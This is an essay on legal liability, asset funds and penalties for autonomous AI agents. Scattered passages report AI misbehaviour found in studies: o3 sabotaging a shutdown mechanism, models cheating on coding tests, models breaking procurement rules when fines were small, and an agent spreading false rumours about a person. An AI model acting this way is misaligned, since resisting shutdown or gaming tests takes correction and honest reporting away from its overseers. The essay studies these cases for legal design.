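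Internet domain names show how a register can make seizure possible. A US law of 1999 lets a trademark owner sue a domain name itself if the court has no power over the person who registered it, or if the trademark owner has tried and failed to find that person. The London department store Harrods sued sixty names that an Argentine company had registered. In 2002 an appeals court confirmed its right to fifty-four of them and revived its claim to the other six. Courts can enforce these claims because a single organisation keeps the master list for each ending, such as .com, and can change who controls a name even if the website has moved to another country. But a claimant who wins such a case can only have the name transferred or cancelled, and gets no damages.

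Leibo and colleagues propose a similar point of control for AI agents, which would need a registered title to do business. A court could seize the title. That would stop a law-abiding agent, but it would raise money only if someone else could buy and use the title. Leibo and colleagues also suggest identities that can't be transferred, so that a bad reputation stays with the agent that earned it. Seizing the title then wouldn't pay for the clinic's records. They also mention that an agent could forfeit a deposit along with its title, and that money could pay for the records.

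Some software may be beyond any court's control. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mix people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace it. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that some of these programs were not "property" under the sanctions legislation, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*. According to 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), the court reasoned that because nobody could change or remove those programs, nobody could own or control them, including their creators.

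The ruling interprets one statute, so Congress could define property more widely in a law on AI agents. A wider definition would not make the programs easier to stop. But for now, an agent built on a large AI model needs far more computing power than a blockchain program can supply. It has to run on somebody's hardware, and a court that can find the hardware's owner can order them to switch the agent off.

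### Building a port

Victims cannot count on finding an agent's wallet, so several writers have concentrated on the places where an agent has to do business. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan were already blocking AI agents that could pay in cryptocurrency. Blycha and colleagues say that banks block agents because they cannot tell what their customer has authorised. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that an agent cannot use ordinary financial services without a legal entity to sponsor it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers the technical side, including tying an agent to a real person or company, certifying what it may do and withdrawing the certificate later.

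Seán Boddy and his co-authors would turn such checks into a legal system. In an abstract that Legal Theory Blog posted in December 2026, they sort agents the way medieval English forest law sorted dogs and wolves, by how dangerous each is and how closely it is tied to an owner. An agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" describing its abilities and identifying whoever was responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable principal could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance before using the open network.

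Jordi Weinstock uses the same comparison in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). He imagines a bank's website that admits only agents with collars, and a shop that lets agents look but not buy. His examples of an ownerless "fox" include an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code for an open-source project. Somebody presumably started that agent, so a collar might have been enough to find them.

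Blycha and colleagues propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture in which nobody could register an agent whose ownership was unclear. An agent that later lost its owner could carry on only until its credential expired or it had gone too long without checking in. After that, every business in the scheme would refuse to deal with it.

If the programmer's agent had needed to check in every month, it would have lost its access almost three years before it reached the clinic's records. Under Boddy's proposal, it could have incorporated, bought $200,000 of insurance and carried on working. The clinic would then have had someone to claim from, though it would surely rather have kept its records. Letting credentials lapse could deprive people of a useful agent, such as the one that settles disputes, but they would have until the credential ran out to find it a new owner.

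Lapsed credentials don't compensate anyone the agent has already harmed. Money for that is much easier to collect while the agent has an owner than afterwards. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration, the highest of which requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be there for claims. If the law had required a bond from the programmer when she started the agent, the clinic could have claimed on it after her death, provided it was still in force.

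*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that AI systems operate through companies owned by a holding company under human control. The holding company could replace a director who died, so an agent would be less likely to lose its owner. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU.

### Would an ownerless agent register?

Boddy and his co-authors believe that wild agents may incorporate of their own accord to get onto the network, a process they call "self-domestication". Weinstock compares this to the story of wolves that sat at the edge of a village and behaved well enough for people to feed them. But many wolves stayed in the forest, and some agents may likewise never incorporate.

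An agent's reason to register depends on what it would lose by not registering. If nearly every bank, shop and hosting company refused unregistered agents, an agent that earned money by tidying databases might do better to register and carry insurance. Blycha and colleagues accept that their scheme does more good the more agents people register, and that someone with enough money and determination could operate outside it. An unregistered agent might steal credentials or pay a person to lend it theirs. Leibo and colleagues fear a market in which poor people sell their identities to AI systems.

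Some agents would not respond to the incentive. Weinstock describes "set it and forget it" agents that keep running after their task is over, and these are unlikely to incorporate. An agent that had already emptied other people's wallets would have a good reason not to incorporate, since doing so would expose its money to their claims. The agents most likely to incorporate are therefore those that trade openly and have little to hide.

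Even a willing agent might have trouble getting insurance, because an insurer would want to know who maintained it and who could switch it off. It also could not form an A-corp without a human owner.

A register would also have to deal with copies. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that copies itself and obtains new credentials to a "phoenix company", which a businessman starts after abandoning an earlier company and its debts. They discuss putting new agents on probation if the same operator's earlier agent has broken the rules. Another option they discuss is to admit a new agent only if an existing organisation agrees to take it on and accept part of the penalty when it does harm. An organisation would think hard before agreeing, but once it had, the clinic could pursue it, and the agent would no longer be ownerless for the clinic's purposes.

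Leibo and colleagues suggest treating agents that defy the system something like medieval outlaws, who lost the law's protection by court order. Other agents would refuse to serve an outlawed agent, and the rules might even let anyone seize its assets without liability. This would be bad for the clinic, because the $30,000 would go to whoever reached the wallet first.

If the agent never registered and nobody can find its wallet, the clinic will get no money from arresting it. In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A levy on registered agents could fund similar compensation for the clinic, though careful deployers would be paying for damage by agents they had nothing to do with.

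## Does a penalty on the agent itself do any good?

Unlike a forfeited cart, an AI agent can read about a penalty before it acts and take it into account. Some writers therefore think that taking an agent's money would make agents behave better, even if the money did not cover the damage. Others think that punishing or destroying the machine would comfort its victims. Doing so might also draw blame away from the people who built or deployed it.

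### How losing money might deter an agent

Arbel and colleagues ask what would happen if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart, never the employee. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but it can't watch everyone constantly. The employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it. Arbel and colleagues think AI agents are in a similar position, because people use them to avoid checking every decision.

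The employee may be afraid of prison, but this argument does not require an AI agent to be afraid of anything. An agent that pursues a goal needs money, permissions and, above all, computing power, without which it cannot run. If the agent loses those resources when it breaks the law, it will be less able to reach its goal. A competent agent would therefore avoid breaking the law even if it attached no value to obeying it.

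Suppose an agent manages a warehouse through an A-corp, the kind of company that Arbel and colleagues want AI agents to run. Skipping a forklift inspection saves $2,000 but creates a one in ten chance of a $50,000 injury. If the A-corp would have to pay for the injury, the added risk costs it $5,000 on average, so an agent trying to keep the warehouse well stocked should pay for the inspection.

But if the A-corp holds only $10,000, that is the most it can lose, so skipping the inspection costs it $1,000 on average and saves $2,000. Losing everything would also end the agent's work, which might be enough to deter an agent with years of work ahead of it. But an agent that will finish its task this afternoon loses nothing if a court empties the account in two years.

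Arbel and colleagues consider the worry that an agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough to ignore the law. They reply that courts could see and confiscate whatever the agent held in an A-corp, and that a lawful way to acquire resources would make breaking the law less attractive. They add that other A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to stop the agent. This reply is fair for agents that still depend on banks and courts, but the worry is about an agent that no longer does.

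*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to make "maximum profit legally" would find loopholes that people could not understand. Penalties would not help, because nobody would know there was anything to punish. Tax lawyers already look for loopholes, but other lawyers can usually work out what they have done.

### Which agent should lose the money?

To hold a person responsible, a court has to trace what an agent did back to whoever was using it. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin" identity. Deterring the agent itself requires what they call "thick" identity, which means telling agents apart by their goals. A register that names the owner of every agent would provide thin identity but not thick identity.

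They explain the difference with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, fining Anna gives Betty no reason to stop. But if each twin is equally happy whichever of them succeeds, a court would have to fine both to deter them. Fining only the guilty one would achieve little, because the other could carry on for both. Anna might even confess to what Betty had done, or hand over her money so that no court could take it.

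AI agents make this much harder. Suppose that, in the story about the slow internet connection, one of the assistant's 17 copies breaks into the contractor's network. If all the copies are working towards the same end, taking one copy's budget leaves 16 others to finish the job. If each pursues only its own task, penalizing another copy would not deter the one that broke in. The group may also include models from several companies. An agent that lasts for years may have its model, instructions and memory replaced one after another, until it is unclear whether it is still the agent that did the harm. Inspecting a model's weights cannot settle the matter, because researchers cannot reliably read its goals from them.

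Models may not all treat their copies alike. Arbel and colleagues infer from an experiment by Palisade Research that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. In 79 of 100 early trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. It resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of itself. Models that already resisted did so more often when they read that the computer held their only copy. The experiment is weak evidence for the inference, because a small change of wording can change a model's behavior for many reasons.

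Arbel and colleagues' solution is to let the agents choose which other agents to share control with. An A-corp's managing agent has a reason to share control only with agents whose goals are compatible with its own, because the A-corp loses money and may fail if it chooses badly. For example, an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul would be unwise to give full control to a copy told to book one to Copenhagen, but it could safely let that copy look up taxis to the airport. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to be run by agents with compatible goals, so a fine on the company would set back the goals that led to the harm.

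This cleverly avoids a hard philosophical question, but it relies on badly run A-corps failing, and some will injure people before they do. The A-corp's human owner might also take the money out before the agent can use it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner might instead pay the agent a sort of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. Without such an arrangement, a fine may cost the owner a lot of money but have little effect on the agent.

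### Do models respond to penalties?

Few experiments have tested this directly. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptical readers to try an online simulation in which models face changing legal incentives, but their article reports no results from it.

The closest test is in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which ran a simulated town 79 times. Its agents, built on a Grok model, could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. In some runs, agents could report a crime and have the offender punished. Punishment had no visible effect on the offender. In one of the paper's four studies, the median time between an agent's punishment and its next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them.

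A single agent, which the researchers had prompted to cause conflict, committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 punishments, so the result is weak evidence about agents with more ordinary instructions. There was some sign of deterrence among the other agents. In four of five matched pairs of runs, there were fewer crimes when a signed record let victims prove 92 per cent of their reports than when they relied on witnesses and could prove only 42 per cent. Blocking crimes beforehand worked far better. Software that refused forbidden actions stopped all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs. The researchers designed that software themselves, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

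Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* that models can respond strongly to a fine, though sometimes in the wrong direction. They asked twelve models to buy toner cartridges for a company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When told that the law required a certified supplier, with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models chose one every time.

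The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Five models still obeyed every time, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in only 34 per cent of trials. It obeyed every time again when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents treated it as a price. Each figure rests on at most 25 trials, so the margin of error is wide, but the fall from 100 to 34 per cent is well outside it.

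These results support the claim that some models weigh costs and benefits. But the company would have paid the fine, so the models were protecting their employer's money, not their own. The results also suggest a danger in setting up an agent with very little money. If the agent can lose only $2,400, it may treat that sum as the price of breaking the law.

News of punishment elsewhere sometimes had a large effect. When Grok 4.1 Fast read that another company had been fined, it obeyed in 92 per cent of trials, up from 8 per cent. But a tight deadline reduced every model's rate of obedience to 9 per cent or less when the fine was small and the rule was stated as information instead of a command.

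Warning models that they will be watched may have less effect than one would expect. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so that a model could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the 600 trials, they told the model that a human auditor would review every change. This warning had no statistically significant effect after they corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its trials, while two Claude models never did.

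In a further 280 trials, Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, and no model cheated. Much of the earlier cheating may therefore have come from conflicting instructions rather than from a calculation that cheating was worth the risk. The study did not test a penalty for cheating. Some trials included a threat to shut the model down, but only to pressure it to finish.

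Other experiments have had mixed results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with people who had earlier played a game in which players contribute to a shared pot. When players could punish one another, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while the models' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32. The models often punished the most generous players, which is unlikely to encourage generosity. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports that selfish strategies died out in a small simulation once the researchers fixed the size of the punishments. The researchers had assigned those strategies to the agents, so the experiment tested which strategies survive, not whether punishment deters a model.

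In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime fell as the perceived punishment became more severe. But the model was playing human citizens, so the result mainly reflects what it had learned about people. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that neither threats nor offers of a tip made a meaningful difference to how well models answered difficult test questions, though it tested performance rather than obedience to the law.

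None of these experiments shows an agent behaving better because a court took something from it. Emptying a wallet does not change the model's weights. For the agent to learn from the loss, somebody has to record it in the agent's memory or instructions, or train the next model on it. Court orders face the same difficulty. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that courts normally enforce orders by threatening to hold people in contempt, and that even ordering a robot to stop doing something will often be complicated. It is usually easier to order a person to change the software.

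### Would punishing the machine help the victim?

A person injured by an agent may care less about deterrence than about what happens to the agent. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) begins with a driver who hits a pedestrian. A charity quickly pays the pedestrian everything a court would have awarded, and the driver walks away and perhaps never thinks about the accident again. Mulligan expects many people in the pedestrian's position to feel that something is missing. She calls what is missing satisfaction, meaning the restoration of a victim's standing after somebody has treated them badly.

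Mulligan then imagines a gardening robot that learns from experience and starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of the same model does this, and the programmers can't explain why. The manufacturer might still have to pay, but she thinks the victim could reasonably be angry with the robot, as one might be with a dog that bites the postman. She proposes that the law sometimes hand the robot over to the victim, to keep or smash with a baseball bat. This is close to the Roman surrender of a slave or an animal, except that its main purpose is to make the victim feel better.

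Mulligan answers the objection that robots feel no pain by saying that the point of a penalty is to help the victim. She also considers the objection that robots are not morally responsible, and replies that a robot without any moral status doesn't deserve to be spared either. She takes the objection about innocent owners more seriously, because she accepts much of the criticism of American civil forfeiture. If a robot is worth far more than the damage, she would consider letting the owner pay instead, or having someone inspect the robot's code or erase its memory.

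Psychological research only partly supports Mulligan's argument. She cites research in which revenge made people dwell on the offence for longer. In another study, people found revenge satisfying only if the offender understood why it was happening, and a robot may not be able to show that it understands. Mulligan therefore wants a court or another authority to approve the punishment in public, so that the victim gets some recognition. These studies were about people taking revenge on people. She concludes that the law should punish robots if this turns out to help their victims.

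Members of the public seem to share both the wish to punish AI agents and the doubts about doing so. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues questioned 3,559 people in two studies. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, although they did not think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved, and they were unwilling to let agents own the assets they would need to pay a fine.

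Punishing software gives the victim even less satisfaction than punishing a robot does. If a court deleted the agent that cancelled the boiler inspection in Sacramento, the guest in hospital would have nothing to hold or smash, and the same model might go on arranging repairs for a hundred other landlords. Mulligan herself notes that many people who sue mainly want an apology, and the management company could give the guest one without deleting the agent.

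Mulligan's argument also carries a risk for victims. She says the best answer to what legally caused the broken windows is "The robot". A company could use that answer as a defence, and California has banned a version of it. Mulligan accepts that the law could still make the company pay, so a legislature that adopted her idea would need to state clearly that it must.

### What happens when a regulator orders a deletion?

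American regulators already make companies destroy models, but they do it to address the company's conduct, not to punish the software. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data it had harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from that data.

In 2021 the commission settled with Everalbum, a company that had used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition and had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and the models it had built with users' photographs. It paid no fine, and its customers received no money. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. It also paid a $1.5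 million civil penalty, but that money went to the government.

The Rite Aid case involved more direct harm. The pharmacy chain's facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters, and according to the commission, staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. A 2023 settlement banned the company from using such systems for security for five years and made it delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. This protected future shoppers, but the settlement gave no money to people staff had already followed, searched or accused.

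The company bears the cost of a deletion, because it loses what it spent building the model. Deletion is a sensible way to stop a company from keeping something it got by breaking the law. Customers who relied on the model may also suffer. But unlike the sale of an arrested ship, deletion raises no money for victims. If the model is a struggling company's most valuable asset, destroying it could even leave victims with less.

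Victims get paid when an order or settlement also requires the company to pay them. In 2024 the antivirus company Avast, which had sold its customers' browsing data, agreed to pay $16.5 million intended for those customers. It also had to delete the data it had passed to its subsidiary and any algorithms made from that data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a private lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Authors and publishers were to share about $3,000 for each book covered. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated copies but did not have to delete its models. The authors had good reason to prefer this settlement to one that deleted the models but gave them no money.

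### Does blaming the machine let people off?

A penalty on the agent would leave victims worse off if it led courts to demand less from the people behind it. Laboratory experiments suggest this is a real risk, but not inevitable.

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl let participants punish people who had delegated a task when the result harmed someone else. Delegators escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated to a machine rather than to another person. A manager might therefore have a reason to give an unpleasant decision to software even if the software was no better at making it.

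How people describe a machine may also matter. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo reports three studies that used stories based on real incidents. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more. When Joo gave the AI human details such as a name and a hobby, they also tended to blame the company less. Naming the agent in the title of a court case might have a similar effect on a jury, but we can't infer that from people's responses to short stories.

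People do not always blame the machine, however. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants about fatal accidents in cars that a human and a computer drove together. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or computer. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the computer less than the human. The driver might then take blame that belonged to the company that made the car.

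Delegating a task to a machine can also make people less honest. Nils Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), published in *Nature*. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it.

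Far fewer participants were honest when they could give vague instructions. Some only had to choose a goal for the machine, on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to. Between 12 and 16 per cent of this group were honest. Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were much more likely than human assistants to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible.

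A penalty on the machine would not affect the person who chose profit on that scale and kept the winnings. Still, participants were playing for small sums and were not going to be sued. A company that sets a vague sales target for its agent has more to gain by cheating, but it also has lawyers, a reputation and possibly a regulator to think about.

The experiments on blame resemble court cases even less. Participants reacted quickly to simple situations, without hearing weeks of evidence, listening to lawyers for both sides or applying a legal test. A judge who decides that a contract binds the deployer does not have to decide how much blame the deployer deserves. But juries in many American states divide responsibility for an accident into percentages, and each defendant may have to pay only its own share. Instinctive reactions to machines could affect how juries set those percentages.

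Suppose a legislature lets juries assign a share of the responsibility to the agent in the Sacramento case, and the agent has a fund of $50,000. The guest's injuries cost $400,000. The jury finds the management company 60 per cent responsible and the agent 40 per cent. If each pays only its own share, the company owes $240,000 and the agent owes $160,000. The agent can pay only $50,000, so the guest receives $290,000. If the jury had not been allowed to blame the agent and had held the company wholly responsible, she could have claimed the full $400,000 from the company.

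## Would separate funds make developers and deployers less careful?

A small fund can leave the guest in Sacramento without full compensation. It may also make accidents more likely, because a deployer with little to lose has as much reason to skimp on safety as the warehouse agent whose A-corp held only $10,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after the lawyers' term for someone who can't pay what a court may award.

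The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm. He can't lose more than $30,000, so he has no more reason to prevent this accident than one that would cost $30,000. Someone who thinks only about his own money will take a precaution if:

*cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the assets at risk*

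### Ten small funds instead of one

Suppose the Sacramento management company now uses ten AI agents, each arranging gas safety inspections for a different group of buildings. If one of them cancels the wrong inspection, an explosion could cause $10 million of harm. The company could pay an engineer $50,000 a year to check every cancellation, which would cut the annual chance of an explosion from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

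If the company is liable for all the harm and can afford to pay, the engineer saves it 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 a year on average, so it hires her. If the law lets victims collect only from a single $6 million fund, she saves the company $60,000, and it still hires her. But if the company divides the $6 million into ten funds of $600,000, victims of an explosion can collect from only one. The engineer then saves the company $6,000, so it doesn't hire her.

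| Most the company can lose in an explosion | What the engineer saves it each year | Does it hire her? | Chance of an explosion | Average yearly loss that victims can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, with full liability | $100,000 | Yes | 1% | Nothing |
| $6 million, from one fund | $60,000 | Yes | 1% | $40,000 |
| $600,000, from one of ten funds | $6,000 | No | 2% | $188,000 |

The company has set aside $6 million whether it has one fund or ten. Dividing the money makes an explosion twice as likely and leaves the victims with $9.4 million of unpaid losses instead of $4 million. This happens only because the law limits the company's liability to the amount in the fund. If victims could empty the fund and then sue the company for the rest, the company would still have $10 million to lose and would hire the engineer.

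A low limit can also encourage a company to use agents when it would be better not to. Suppose the ten agents save the company $30,000 a year in wages. With ten small funds it expects to lose only $12,000 a year to explosions, so the agents look profitable, although they cause $200,000 of harm in an average year.

These figures assume strict liability, under which the company has to pay even if it was careful. Shavell found the problem less serious under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. Suppose the company has two funds of $3 million each. Under strict liability, hiring the engineer saves it $30,000, which is less than she costs. Under negligence, hiring her removes the whole 2 per cent risk of having to pay, which is worth $60,000, so the company hires her. With ten funds, she would save it at most $12,000, and the company would not hire her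 under either rule. Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but it would therefore also make it more important that agents have enough money behind them.

The formula leaves out conscience, reputation and the fear of prosecution, any of which might persuade a real company to hire the engineer anyway.

### When the same model fails everywhere

Dividing a fleet among separate companies takes some paperwork and an expensive ship for each company, whereas copying an AI agent costs almost nothing. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers the consequences of such cheap copying in a paper on legal personhood for AI, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats personhood as a way to give owners separate pools of assets and limited liability, and asks when developers and deployers would still take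 enough care.

Zucca argues that easy copying defeats capital requirements set for each entity. If a law required $600,000 for every agent, the Sacramento company could comply with its ten small funds as easily as with its single large one. He adds that even entities of a few units keep most of the protection. If the company grouped its agents in pairs, it would have $1.2 million at risk in an explosion. The engineer would then save it $12,000, still far less than she costs.

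Zucca next considers agents that run on the same model. An insurer can cover a thousand drivers because they rarely all crash on the same day, but a thousand agents with the same defect might all fail at once, and their deployers may be unable to repair the model. The developer's decisions therefore matter most, but Zucca thinks current liability rules make the developer bear only a small fraction of the harm caused by the model's defects.

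Zucca compares this with securitisation, in which a bank bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The bank then has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. In his comparison, the developer is the bank and the victims are the investors who are first in line for payment. Unlike investors, who can demand a better price for a risky loan, the victims of an AI agent cannot charge anyone for the risk they bear.

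Suppose a thousand companies use agents built on one model, and each agent has a $20,000 fund. A defect makes every agent do $100,000 of damage, or $100 million in total. The funds pay $20 million and leave $80 million unpaid. For $500,000, the developer could have run a test that cut the chance of this defect from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The test is worth running because it prevents $1 million of harm on average. It would reduce the developer's expected liability by $800,000 if the developer had to pay the whole unpaid $80 million, but by only $40,000, less than the cost of the test, if it had to pay 5 per cent of that sum.

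Zucca chose 5 per cent because securitisation rules make a lender keep at least that share of the risk. He concludes that a developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. He acknowledges that the 5 per cent rule has a different purpose, so the comparison shows how far his answer is from existing practice, not what the law should copy.

If nobody outside the developer can observe its safety work, Zucca would make the developer pay for the full harm, including the part that the deployers' funds could cover, presumably because deployers would pay more for a safer model only if they could tell it was safer. In the example, a $900,000 test would still be worth running, but a developer responsible only for the unpaid $80 million would skip it unless its customers would pay extra for a tested model.

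Zucca also warns against copying the rules that insurance regulators use to keep insurers solvent. One common standard requires enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 per cent probability, or all but the worst year in 200. Suppose a shared defect has a 0.4 per cent chance, or one in 250, of causing $2 billion of harm in any year. Because that is rarer than one year in 200, the rule may require no capital for it. If the developer cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, it prevents an average of $6 million of harm a year, but its capital requirement does not fall, so the rule gives it no reward for preventing the kind of failure that would hurt the most people.

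This is an economic argument, with no measurements of how AI companies behave. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive will also make its premise that developers bear little of the harm less true, but only for some kinds of harm to individuals.

### What happened in other industries

Manufacturers faced a similar choice over work that exposed people to dangerous substances. A worker may fall ill decades after the exposure, by which time a small employer may have closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined whether large firms avoided paying by leaving dangerous tasks to smaller ones. They statistically analysed small firms that entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when the liability rules changed, and linked those changes to substantial shifts in how quickly small firms entered risky industries. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb,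 in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, likewise found that firms exposed to such liability were more likely to leave stages of production to others.

This fits the theory, but small firms may enter an industry for other reasons. If liability raises large firms' costs and prices, a newcomer may see an opportunity without planning to go bankrupt. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a study of toxic spills in American states, concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous. It also concludes that spills became rarer and less severe in states where polluters were liable even when they were not at fault, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that states with worse spills were more likely to pass such laws. Liability can therefore make an industry safer even if some firms in it cannot pay.

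Better evidence comes from a change in the law on who pays to clean up pollution. The US Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million per site. If a subsidiary went bankrupt, courts in some parts of the country made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected this approach and ruled that a parent was liable as the operator of a polluting plant only if it had run the plant directly.

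*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared plants in regions where parents gained this protection with plants in regions where courts had already used a narrow test. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, averaging 2.8 subsidiary plants each, and the comparisons were between plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution at the newly protected companies' plants rose 5 to 9 per cent relative to the other plants.

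Akey and Appel found no significant change in the plants' output or employment, but the plants did 15 to 17 per cent less of the kind of pollution control that involves changing equipment or chemical processes. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where a parent's protection matters most. The parents that gained most from the ruling rose in value by about 1 per cent around the time of the Supreme Court hearing.

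This is strong evidence that limited liability can make companies less careful, because the ruling changed what parent companies might owe without changing the plants or the chemicals. But the effect was modest, and most pollution control continued. A newer study reports a larger figure, with each extra layer of companies associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. However, companies with dirtier factories may create more layers, so the layers may not have caused all the difference.

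New York taxi owners split up their businesses much as a deployer might split up its agents. A cab severely injured John Walkovszky in the early 1960s. According to his complaint in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the cab belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton held shares. Each company owned two cabs and apparently carried only the insurance the law required, $10,000 per cab. The companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. The New York Court of Appeals said this arrangement seemed fairly common in the industry. Nobody compared the drivers' accident records with those of other fleets, so the case is evidence that owners divide their assets to limit claims, but not that they then hire worse drivers.

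### Why limit anyone's liability?

Akey and Appel note that people often credit limited liability with helping economies and capital markets grow. A retired teacher can put £1,000 into each of twenty companies without studying how they handle their chemical waste, because the most she can lose is £20,000. If she could lose her house over a single accident at one of them, she might invest only in companies she could watch closely, or in none.

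Economists who make this argument for ordinary shareholders find it weaker for a parent company, which already controls its subsidiary and can supervise it much more easily than the teacher can. A deployer is in the parent's position, because it chooses what the agent does and can pay someone to check the agent's work. The deployer is also usually a limited company. The Sacramento company's shareholders would not have to pay for an explosion even if the company owed the full amount. Capping what the company owes for its agents would add a second layer of protection, which needs a better justification than the first.

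Arbel and colleagues also hope that limited liability would encourage the registration of AI agents. Full liability for agents would give a careful company no reason to prefer people to agents that make fewer mistakes, unless the rules on fault were stricter for agents. An employer already has to pay in full for its employees' negligence at work.

### Adding the funds together

Zucca would add up the liability of all the entities under common control. If the Sacramento company's ten funds had to pay one another's debts, the company would again have $6 million at risk from an explosion, and it would hire the engineer. New York law may already allow something like this in a clear case. The judges who refused to hold Carlton personally liable accepted that the ten taxi companies might be one business, in which case they "would be liable to each other's creditors".

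This remedy would work well against a company that makes a hundred copies of an agent and gives each a tiny fund. It would work less well against a company that hires an independent contractor to run its riskiest agents, as manufacturers seem to have done with dangerous work. The contractor might have only one customer and very little money, but a court could add the contractor's debts to the customer's only if it decided that the customer controlled the contractor.

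Pooling the funds also can't help if they are all needed at once. If a faulty model made the ten agents cause ten explosions, the victims would have $100 million of losses and $6 million to share, whether or not the funds were pooled.

### Making the developer pay

The developer is the obvious party to make liable for failures of that kind. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the rules for nuclear power, argues for giving developers more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because operators can then do less to prevent harm, especially if the developer knows much more about the model. The developer can also test a model once for the benefit of everyone who uses it.

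This argument is convincing for a defect in the model, but the developer did not decide to let an agent cancel gas inspections without asking anyone. The deployer still needs a reason to hire the engineer. Both should therefore be liable, and the victim needs a rule for what happens if one of them can't pay.

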